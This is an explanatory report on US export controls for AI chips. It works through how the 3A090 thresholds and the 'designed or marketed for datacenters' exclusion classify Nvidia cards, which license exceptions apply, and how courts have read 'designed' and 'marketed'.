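# Defining "designed or marketed for data centers" in export control law

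## US export controls on AI chips and how they measure a chip

US export controls on AI chips restrict which advanced processors companies may export and to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first set in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, and has revised them several times since. A revision in October 2023 made the treatment of some chips depend on whether they are "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Most of the controls depend on numbers that an engineer can calculate from a chip's specifications, but this phrase concerns what a product is for. That is harder to determine because chips that train AI models and chips that render video game graphics are similar and sometimes use the same silicon.

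In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it controls these chips because AI models trained on them can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It said China wants such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

### Licenses and classification

An export license is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular recipient. Most American exports don't need one. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set these requirements for civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. The EAR also apply when someone ships a covered item from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country, and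 they cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

BIS enforces the EAR and normally writes them too, although when it announced its latest chip rule, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it credited the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its regulations where earlier texts had "artificial intelligence".)

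An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Letters after a period mark paragraphs within an entry, so 3A090.a covers the stronger tier of chips and 3A090.b the weaker tier. Goods that fall under the EAR but match no entry are designated EAR99, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the list.

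Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination. When several reasons apply, BIS grants a license only if the application passes under every applicable policy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*. A chip that narrowly misses 3A090 usually falls under 3A991, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters can ship it to far more destinations without a license. A lot of money can therefore depend on the classification, the decision about which ECCN, if any, covers an item.

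The exporter normally makes that decision. BIS could hardly make it for everyone, since a company or trade group commenting on the 2022 rules estimated that they affected tens of millions of components, other goods, software and technologies. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for a formal ruling on up to six items at a time. Chip makers also publish figures for their customers to use, and a distributor that did not design the chip will often have little other information. AMD (2026) lists an older export measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, for its EPYC server processors and warns that the calculations may change without notice. Intel does much the same for its own processors and links to their classifications.

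Few exporters ship bare chips. A graphics card or server that contains a 3A090 chip is listed separately, either under 4A090, the companion entry for computers and assemblies, or under one of several paragraphs ending in ".z". BIS created the .z paragraphs for goods that already belonged to another entry but also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. Under all of these entries, the measurement is always of the chip inside. Exporters have to flag .z goods in their customs filings even when a shipment is worth less than $2,500.

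According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, the license requirement covers three groups of countries of concern, known as D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule of November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Sales in these five countries to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau also need a license, wherever the chips are going.

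### Data centers and shared dies

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses networked computers called servers, along with their power supply and cooling. Websites, banks and cloud services rely on data centers. To train a large AI model, a developer spreads the work over thousands of chips in a data center, and the chips constantly exchange results. Most of these chips were developed from graphics processors, which Nvidia, AMD and others first built to draw images on a screen. Graphics and AI both require many simple calculations at the same time, so progress in one has tended to help the other.

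A chip does its calculations on its die, a rectangle of silicon a few hundred square millimeters in area. A new die is expensive to design, and makers recover the cost by selling the same one in several products. These products can have different circuit boards, amounts of memory and driver software, the programs through which a computer controls the card. Makers may also switch off some of the die's processing units, often because of manufacturing defects, or cap its speed. Nvidia's AD102 die, for example, is in the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card for home computers; the RTX 6000 Ada, a more expensive workstation card for engineers, film studios and other professionals; and the L40, a card for data center servers.

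A test that looks only at the silicon will give similar results for all three.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The 3A090 entry measures a chip in two ways. The names of both measures appear in single quotation marks, which the control list uses for terms that an entry defines for its own purposes.

Total processing performance, or TPP, expresses how much arithmetic a chip can do:

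TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and neural networks spend most of their computing time on these operations. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets customarily count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually take the "TOPS" or "TFLOPS" figure from the datasheet and multiply it by the bit length.

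Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The formula cancels out this difference by multiplying operations per second by bit length, so 300 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 150 trillion at 16 bits both give 2,400. If the results differ across bit lengths, the highest one counts.

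TPP is calculated from a chip's ordinary, or "dense", speed, which may not be the speed advertised on its datasheet. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, a technique called sparsity, and makers often advertise the resulting speed, which may be double the dense one.

The other measure relates that performance to the size of the silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimeters

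The applicable area covers only logic dies, which perform calculations, and only those with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional switches found in modern chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) clarified what to count. Exporters must count the whole area of a logic die, including any memory circuits built into it, but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a maker stacks one logic die on another, the area of every level counts. Many chips now combine several small dies, or chiplets, in one package. For these, the exporter adds up the areas of the non-planar logic chiplets and leaves out the planar ones, which makes it harder for a designer to lower a chip's density by adding cheap planar silicon.

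Suppose a chip performs 300 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, on a single modern die of 400 square millimeters. Its TPP is 300 × 8 = 2,400, and its performance density is 2,400 ÷ 400 = 6.0. Someone who used a sparse figure of 600 trillion from the datasheet would wrongly get a TPP of 4,800, which is an important threshold in the rules.

### The thresholds

A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets either of the two conditions in that paragraph.

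| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first condition | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second condition | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first condition | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second condition | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The invented chip has only half the TPP required by the first condition of 3A090.a, but its density of 6.0 narrowly places it in that stronger tier anyway. If the same circuits were on a die of 406 square millimeters, the density would be about 5.91 and the chip would drop to 3A090.b.

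Switching off part of the die has a similar effect, because the idle silicon still counts as area. If a quarter of its processing units were off and its speed fell in proportion, the chip would have a TPP of 1,800 and a density of 4.5, again placing it in 3A090.b. Below 200 trillion operations per second, its TPP would be under 1,600 and it would fall outside both tiers. A maker can therefore sell versions of the same die that fall in different tiers or outside both.

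These thresholds date from October 2023 and still apply in December 2026, although BIS has changed much of the text and licensing policy around them. A January 2025 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) revised 3A090.a and added a note about chips from foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some license applications for China and Macau. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that review is limited to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a license under the new policy.

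Morrison Foerster lists no changes to the thresholds in the November 2026 rule either. The rule does use TPP in a new license requirement. Exporters now need a license for chips that they know will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Five thousand of the invented chips would total exactly 12,000,000 TPP.

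### Why BIS rewrote the test in 2023

The October 2022 version of 3A090 also had a performance limit of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that both met that limit and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. A maker could therefore avoid the control by slowing a chip's connection to other chips without reducing its computing performance, as Nvidia did when it turned its A100 chip into the A800 for Chinese customers.

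The 2023 rule dropped connection speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 became enough by itself to meet it. The performance density condition addressed a different workaround. Under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer who could not get one chip rated at 4,800 could buy two rated at 2,400 and link them. The invented chip is of this kind, and the density condition covers it.

BIS presented the revision partly as a simplification. It had received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rules, and one complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. BIS disagreed, but said it was simplifying the calculations in 3A090 and making the controls more focused, which should reduce the burden on companies. It also meant to restrict China's access further. The calculation did become simpler, since an exporter no longer had to work out how fast data moves in and out of a chip. Whether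 the control became more focused is less clear. Gaming cards do not need fast connections to thousands of other chips and mostly lack them, so the condition BIS removed had excluded them from the 2022 control, no matter how fast they could compute.

Gaming cards had no such protection under the new test. The density measure added to the problem, because a high score mainly reflects a modern manufacturing process and a lot of AI circuitry per square millimeter, and recent gaming cards have both. Without a further provision, BIS would have put ordinary consumer goods under a control meant for military and surveillance uses of AI.

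It therefore added a note that takes a chip out of 3A090 if the chip is neither designed nor marketed for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes this as an exemption for chips for consumer applications, though the note does not mention consumers. The invented chip, with its TPP of 2,400, could qualify if its maker designed and marketed it only for gaming. If the maker designed and marketed it for servers, it would stay in 3A090.a, even with the same TPP and density.

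## What depends on whether a chip is for data centers

The exclusion for non-datacenter chips is one of two places where the phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" changes what an exporter can do. The other is a pair of license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying for a license. License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) covers China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and the exporter has to notify BIS first. License Exception ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized) covers certain other countries and requires no notice. A chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds can end up in one of four positions:

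| Is the chip for data centers? | Performance | Classification | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Meets 3A090.a | 3A090.a | A license |
| Yes | Meets only 3A090.b | 3A090.b | NAC or ACA is enough |
| No | TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | NAC or ACA is enough |
| No | TPP below 4,800 | Outside 3A090 | Nothing under 3A090 |

Whether a chip is for data centers matters most when it reaches 3A090.a through its performance density, with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800. Such a chip needs a license if it is for data centers and is not covered by 3A090 if it is not. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more stay in 3A090.a either way, so the distinction affects only whether the exporter can use a license exception. It matters least for chips that meet only the 3A090.b thresholds, because even the server versions qualify for an exception.

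### The wording of the exclusion and the exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created the exclusion as Note 2 to the 3A090 entry. The note covers chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and "do not have a ...". A chip must meet both conditions, so one with a total processing performance of exactly 4,800 stays in 3A090. So does a much slower chip that its maker sells for data centers, as long as it meets the entry's thresholds.

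Both exceptions are in the EAR section *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security. They apply to everything in 3A090, in the companion entry 4A090 and in nine of the .z paragraphs, "except for items designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" that also meet the parameters of 3A090.a. A server chip that does not meet those parameters therefore still qualifies, as does a gaming chip that meets them but is not designed or marketed for data centers.

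The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced NAC under a heading that called it an exception for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). The heading describes only part of what NAC covers, because the exception is also a route for weaker server hardware to reach China. Every chip in 3A090.b has a TPP below 4,800, since a higher figure would put it in 3A090.a. The note removes all chips in that range that are not for data centers, so only data-center chips remain in 3A090.b. BIS confirmed this in the same rule, which describes the 3A090.b chips eligible for NAC as designed or marketed for use in data centers.

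### Five Nvidia cards

Nvidia's own specifications are enough to classify its cards. The advertised speeds for the cards below assume sparsity, so the dense speed is half the advertised one. The TPP is the dense speed multiplied by the bit length. Other bit lengths give about the same result for these cards.

| Card | Main market | Advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Die area, in mm² | Performance density |
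|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Servers | 485 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 641 at 8 bits | 2,564 | 294.5 | 8.7 |
| A30 | Servers | 661 at 8 bits | 2,644 | 826 | 3.2 |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 1,801 at 4 bits | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 1,321 at 8 bits | 5,284 | 608.5 | 8.7 |

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti contain the same die, the AD104. The L4 has a TPP of 485 ÷ 2 × 8 = 1,940 and a density of 1,940 ÷ 294.5, or about 6.6. The same calculation gives the RTX 4070 Ti a TPP about 32 percent higher and a density of 8.7. Both cards meet the density threshold of 5.92 in 3A090.a. Nvidia sells the L4 for data centers, so exporting it to China requires a license. The RTX 4070 Ti falls outside 3A090 because Nvidia sells it for gaming and its TPP is below 4,800.

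The L4 is thus under stricter control than the RTX 4070 Ti, even though it scores lower on both TPP and density. BIS could not have done this with minimum levels of TPP and density alone, because any limits low enough to catch the L4 would also catch the gaming card.

A Chinese buyer who cannot get L4s can buy RTX 4070 Tis and have more computing performance per card, but the two measures leave out much of what a data center operator pays for. The L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory against the RTX 4070 Ti's 12, so it can hold a larger AI model. It also draws at most 72 watts, while the gaming card draws up to 285, which gives the L4 about three times as much TPP per watt. An operator with a fixed power supply could therefore get considerably more computing out of L4s. These differences make it reasonable to call the L4 a data-center product, but they don't show that a large installation of RTX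 4070 Tis would be harmless.

The comparison also depends on the exporter judging each card as a separate product. If putting the AD104 in one server card made every AD104 a data-center chip, the RTX 4070 Ti would need a license too.

The A30, an older server card, has a higher TPP than the L4 but faces looser controls. Its die is almost three times as large, which lowers its density to about 3.2 and puts it in 3A090.b. An exporter can send it to China under NAC. Both cards are for data centers, so the difference comes entirely from density.

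The RTX 5080, which Nvidia released in January 2025, is the clearest example of a chip whose control status depends on the phrase. Its TPP of 3,602 is more than twice the minimum in the density condition, and its density of 9.5 is well above the limit. It meets the numerical criteria for 3A090.a, as the L4 does, and is excluded only because Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. If Nvidia began to advertise the same card for servers, exporters would need a license to ship it to China.

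The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,284, which is too high for the exclusion, so it remains in 3A090.a. Because it is a gaming card, exporters can use NAC to send it to China. At the end of 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with 14,592 active processing cores instead of 16,384. That lowers the TPP by about 11 percent, to about 4,700, which is just under the limit. The 4090 D therefore falls outside 3A090, and its exporters do not have to notify BIS.

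The limit of 4,800 may cause more trouble as gaming cards improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2023 that it added the note so that the expanded thresholds would not capture more and more non-datacenter chips over time, but the note can prevent this only for chips below a fixed TPP. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card in the RTX 5080's generation, has an advertised speed of 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second and therefore a TPP of 6,704. BIS seems to have expected the note to need work, because it asked the public how to refine its parameters to cover more chips that would not raise concerns about training large AI models.

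### When a chip needs a license

The effect of a license requirement depends on the destination. Under the 2023 rule, BIS generally presumed approval for exports of 3A090 chips to countries other than Macau and those in the arms-embargoed group. For exports to China, it presumed denial. An exporter had to apply for a license to ship L4 cards to either a Gulf state or Shanghai, but could reasonably expect to get one only for the Gulf state.

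In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the phrase part of its review of license applications. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections and clarifications, revised two sections of the EAR that require licenses for certain end uses and for certain activities of US persons. The revised sections required BIS to review license applications case by case if they involved 3A090 chips and related goods other than data-center chips in 3A090.a. BIS called these items less sensitive and said they did not warrant a presumption of denial. The change could matter to an exporter of RTX 4090s who notified BIS under NAC and learned that the shipment needed a license, because BIS would review the application individually instead of presuming denial.

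The January 2026 revision has since extended a similar review to data-center chips in 3A090.a bound for China and Macau, if they are below its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth and the exporter meets certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The L4 is far below both limits. For a card like the L4, "designed or marketed for data centers" now makes less difference to how BIS reviews a license application, but it still determines whether the exporter has to apply.

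### When a chip falls outside 3A090

A chip that qualifies for the exclusion needs no license under 3A090 for any destination. But the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it created the exclusion that such a chip stays on the control list, so it may still need a license under a different entry. Sanctions and controls on particular buyers and uses also still apply, so an exporter cannot send RTX 5080s to Russia just because they are gaming cards.

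A chip excluded from 3A090 is not covered by the November 2026 control on data centers that serve companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster reports that this control covers goods in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs. Gaming cards that meet the exclusion are in none of these groups.

Suppose an operator in Europe buys 4,000 RTX 5080s and rents them all to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP is about 14.4 million, which is over the new control's threshold of 12 million, but the exporter needs no license under that control if Nvidia neither designed nor marketed the card for data centers. About 2,270 RTX 4090s would reach the threshold, and they would count toward it because they are in 3A090.a.

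As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and the November 2026 rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. The exclusion therefore leaves a gap in both the new control on remote access and the older one on shipments. Whether the gap matters depends on how well gaming cards work together in large numbers, which TPP does not measure.

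### Who can use NAC and ACA

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a single license exception, NAC, for all the countries where 3A090 chips needed a license. Exporters had to give notice only for shipments to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. In April 2024 BIS split NAC in two. Shipments that required notice stayed under NAC, and the rest moved to a new exception, ACA. The same chips were eligible for both exceptions.

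Whether an exporter uses License Exception NAC or ACA depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Under the November 2024 text, NAC applies to exports to Macau and the countries in Group D:5, and to companies anywhere that have their headquarters or an ultimate parent there. ACA applies to the other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4. An exporter sending RTX 4090s to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company needs NAC, with advance notice to BIS, but a German-owned company in Germany could receive the same cards without a license exception. ACA also covers transfers within China, so a distributor in Shanghai can transfer RTX 4090s to a customer in Beijing without notifying BIS again.

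Both exceptions require the exporter to have a written purchase order before shipping, except for commercial samples. An exporter who uses NAC must also send documents to BIS on how the maker designed and marketed the product. Some goods with encryption functions must also meet the conditions of a separate encryption exception.

Neither exception overrides the EAR's embargoes or most of its controls on particular end uses and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that these restrictions rule out using the exceptions for countries such as Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Syria. It also deleted a separate ban on using NAC for military buyers, because the broader restriction already covered them. NAC can override only one end-use control, which applies to companies from arms-embargoed countries when they operate elsewhere. Otherwise, the German subsidiary could not have received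 its cards under NAC.

BIS placed the new data center control in part 744 of the EAR. The 2024 wording bars exporters from using license exceptions NAC and ACA when part 744 requires a license, unless the requirement comes from the control on companies from arms-embargoed countries. Under that wording, an exporter could normally use ACA to send A30 cards to a data center in a D:4 country, but would need a license if it knew that the center was giving Chinese companies access to computing power above the threshold.

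The original 2023 text unintentionally meant that adding an advanced AI chip could make a computer easier to export and eligible for NAC or ACA. This was because BIS had exempted goods in the .z paragraphs from some older reasons for control. For example, a computer under entry 4A003 could need a national security license for every country except Canada. With a 3A090 chip inside, the same computer needed a license only for the countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding some close partners.

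BIS restored the older controls in April 2024, saying it wanted to stop exporters from inserting a chip just to qualify for the exceptions. Whether a chip is for data centers therefore doesn't always determine whether the computer containing it needs a license. A computer may need one because of its own characteristics even if its chip qualifies for ACA.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

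In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader set of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide license requirement for the stronger tier of chips and controls on the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a law firm's note, the rule also expanded the list of countries covered by ACA and changed the notification procedures for NAC. It added three new exceptions:

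- Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)
- Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)
- Low Processing Performance (LPP)

The worldwide license requirement probably led to the expansion of ACA. Before 2025, an exporter could send an RTX 4090 to a customer in France without needing any exception. Once 3A090.a required a license everywhere, the same sale would have needed one unless ACA applied there. The phrase "designed or marketed for data centers" would then have affected gaming and server chips in every country, rather than only in those on the restricted lists.

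Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. On May 13, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO later concluded that the press release was itself a rule, so the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

The text of the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* noted that BIS had still not formally removed it. So exporters could read a requirement in the regulations without knowing whether BIS was enforcing it. This was especially unclear where the 2025 rule had moved or rewritten an older requirement.

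One such requirement was that exporters get a license for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which BIS had required since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring, another law firm. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the stronger tier of chips to a different section of the EAR, as part of the worldwide control. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide control, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said on May 31, 2026, that it had not, so an exporter of L4 cards to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany had needed a license throughout.

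The same guidance allowed exporters to rely on the license exceptions listed in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security had clarified in 2024 that these include NAC and ACA. Both exceptions therefore remained available while the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations but not being applied.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The repeal was not complete. Morrison Foerster write that BIS removed most of the rule, including several license exceptions, but kept ACM. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, gives a longer list of what BIS removed. It includes AIA, LPP, the controls on model weights and the national limits on computing power. The exceptions now stand as follows:

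| License exception | Introduced | Status after the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| NAC | October 2023 | In force |
| ACA | April 2024, as a separate exception | In force |
| AIA | January 2025 | Removed |
| LPP | January 2025 | Removed |
| ACM | January 2025 | In force |

The evidence that NAC and ACA survive is indirect but fairly strong. Both are older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule would not by itself remove them, and Gayed does not list either among the deletions. BIS also does not appear to have dropped the phrase "designed or marketed for data centers". Morrison Foerster's account of the new requirements for foundries still describes a presumption that certain chips are in 3A090.a and "designed or marketed for data centers".

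It is less certain which countries ACA now covers. The 2024 wording covered countries in Groups D:1 and D:4. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to others, but the repeal may have reversed this. The uncertainty matters most to exporters to Singapore and the other four countries that BIS added to the license requirement in November 2026, because BIS listed these countries separately from the D groups and the 2024 version of ACA would not cover them. If that version is back in force, a shop in Singapore without a US parent could still import RTX 5080s freely, but its supplier would need a license or some other exception for the RTX 4090.

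## What "designed", "marketed" and "datacenter" can mean in law

BIS left "designed", "marketed" and "datacenters" undefined when it added them to 3A090 in 2023, and it asked the public for a better definition. The control list puts double quotation marks around terms defined in part 772 for the whole EAR, and single marks around terms defined in the entry itself. The note that creates the exclusion has single marks around "total processing performance" but no marks around the other three terms, so a court would probably start from their ordinary meaning. No court appears to have interpreted them in 3A090 yet, but courts have interpreted similar wording elsewhere.

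### Either word is enough

The exclusion for chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" covers only chips that are neither designed nor marketed for that use, just as a restaurant "not open on Saturdays or Sundays" is closed on both days. A chip therefore stays in 3A090 if its maker designed it for data centers but never advertised it, or designed it for games but advertised it for data centers.

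The wording of license exceptions NAC and ACA counts against a looser reading that an exporter might argue for, under which a chip qualifies if it is either not designed or not marketed for data centers. Those exceptions exclude 3A090.a items "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter", and meeting either condition is plainly enough to exclude an item. BIS wrote the note and the original NAC in the same rule, so it presumably meant the same thing by the same words. The looser reading would also be easy to abuse, since a maker could free a server chip from the control by not marketing it for data centers.

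### "Designed": the maker's purpose and the chip's features

"Designed" can refer to what the designer intended or to what the finished product is like. The two agree for most products, but they can differ for chips because many features are useful for both games and AI.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered almost the same phrase four decades earlier in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), a case about drug paraphernalia. An Illinois village required shops to have a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop, Flipside, sold pipes, rolling papers and "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. It sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it, arguing that the wording was unconstitutionally vague.

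The Court disagreed, holding that "designed" covers at least an item "principally used with illegal drugs by virtue of its objective features", meaning features the manufacturer gave it. The shop's or customer's intent was irrelevant to this half of the phrase. Roach clips met the test, and the local police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything but smoking cannabis. Ordinary pipes did not, because people mainly use them for other things.

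A court that read 3A090 this way would ask whether the card's construction makes it mainly a data-center product. The L4 would almost certainly qualify and the RTX 4070 Ti would not. But the Court did not say how broadly "designed" could be read. It only had to decide whether the ordinance clearly covered some of Flipside's stock, and Flipside had conceded that the word referred to an item's physical characteristics.

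The First Circuit Court of Appeals gave a broader meaning to a related term, "specially designed", in *United States of America v. Walter L. Lachman* (Dyk, 2004). The case concerned a control panel for a hot isostatic press, a machine that can make carbon materials dense enough for missile parts. Exporters needed a license for presses with a chamber at least 5 inches wide, and for controls "specially designed" for them.

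The defendants had contracted to supply India with an 18-inch press, but in January 1987 they changed the order to a 4.9-inch one, just below the limit. On the same day, the company's president signed a letter saying that the equipment delivered with it would have spare capacity for a larger press. The panel could control five heating zones, although the small press had only two. In 1991 the defendants' engineers connected it to a larger press they had bought from a Swiss manufacturer.

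The defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed exclusively for controlled presses. They had some support in the 1975 minutes of COCOM, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to Communist countries. The American delegation had told COCOM that the term meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". A 2008 decision in the same case, *US v. Walter Lachman*, called this perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence. The evidence had helped persuade the trial judge to acquit them after a jury found them guilty.

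The First Circuit reinstated the convictions. Dictionaries supported both the broad and the narrow meaning, so Dyk chose the one that better served the export statute's national security purpose. Under an exclusive-use test, an exporter could escape the control by giving a sensitive product a second, harmless use. The court held that a device is specially designed for a controlled product if someone "intentionally created" it for use with that product and it can in fact be used that way. A device that could work with a controlled product only in theory does not qualify.

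Under this test, a card that its maker planned for both home computers and servers is designed for data centers, but a gaming card that happens to run in a server is not. The two cases therefore lead to different results for a chip whose maker planned it mainly for games and partly for servers. The wording in *Hoffman Estates* is closer to that of the 3A090 note. Dyk wrote in a footnote that the case was not instructive on "specially designed", but the note does not contain the word "specially". *Lachman* is closer in subject, and the court's concern about evasion in that case applies equally to chips. A court seems more likely to follow *Lachman*, and could do so without contradicting the Supreme Court, which stated only the minimum that "designed" covers.

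*Lachman* is difficult to apply to shared dies. Nvidia presumably planned the AD104 for both gaming cards and the L4, so a test applied to the die itself would defeat the exclusion. Dyk interpreted the press control in light of its purpose, and the same method here favors judging each finished product separately.

### Why the definition of "specially designed" does not apply

The EAR now have a general definition of "specially designed", but the exclusion in 3A090 does not use that term. In 1988, when the defendants in *Lachman* shipped their panel, the term appeared more than 100 times on the control list without a general definition. In 1991 the export agency added a definition for missile technology that required exclusive use. It asked for comments on a general definition in 1997 but still had not published one when *Lachman* was decided in 2004.

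BIS adopted the present definition in 2013, as part of a reform in which the Commerce and State departments moved many less sensitive military items from State's control list to Commerce's. Export lawyers call it "catch and release". The first stage catches an item if either of these is true:

- As a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance, characteristics or functions described in the control list entry.
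- It is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item.

The second stage releases some of the parts, accessories and software caught by the first. Screws, washers, wire and similar items are released whatever their shape. A part is also released if it has the same function and performance as one in an unlisted product already in production, and its form and fit are the same or equivalent. Other releases cover general-purpose parts and parts that the developer knew would go into both listed and unlisted products. An exporter who relies on what the developer knew must have documents from the time of development to show it.

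The reform aimed to base control lists on objective criteria instead of a designer's intent. An exporter who did not design a product often cannot find out what the designer intended, and even officials had disagreed about what "specially designed" meant. In *Lachman*, former Commerce officials swore that they had understood the term to mean exclusive use, while prosecutors argued otherwise. The trial judge withheld sentencing for eight years and spent part of that time reviewing the term's history, including classified minutes.

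The 2013 definition still gives intent a limited role. Its first stage can catch a part regardless of intent, but some of the releases that can then exclude the part depend on the developer's knowledge, which is close to intent.

The first stage would catch the *Lachman* panel, since it was an accessory for use with a listed press. But the defendants also made it for the 4.9-inch press, which was not listed. If they had documents from the time to prove this, the panel might qualify for release today. A double purpose has the opposite effect in 3A090, because a chip designed for both games and data centers is designed for data centers.

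The other releases don't apply to 3A090 either. An exporter cannot remove a server chip from 3A090 by showing that it performs the same function as an uncontrolled gaming chip. Development records are still useful, though, because "designed" in 3A090 depends at least partly on what the maker planned.

### "Marketed": by whom, to whom, where and when

One company normally designs a chip, but dozens may sell it in different countries over several years. The exclusion does not specify whose marketing counts.

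In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the "marketed" half of the phrase "transparently clear" and said it described a retailer's deliberate display and marketing of goods. Flipside, the shop in the case, had put the magazine *High Times* and books about drugs close to its pipes and colored rolling papers. Under the village's guidelines, the same pipe could need a license in one shop but not in another, depending on what was next to it.

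That approach suits a shop-licensing ordinance better than an export classification, because an ECCN is supposed to describe a product no matter who ships it. If every seller's advertising counted separately, a chip could be in 3A090 when one distributor exported it and outside when another did. The documents BIS requires under NAC suggest that BIS looks mainly at the maker's marketing.

The maker's marketing is therefore the natural starting point, but other marketing may count too. An exporter who advertises a gaming card for servers would struggle to argue that only the maker's website matters, because the exporter needs the license, much as Flipside did, and has chosen to sell the card for the controlled use.

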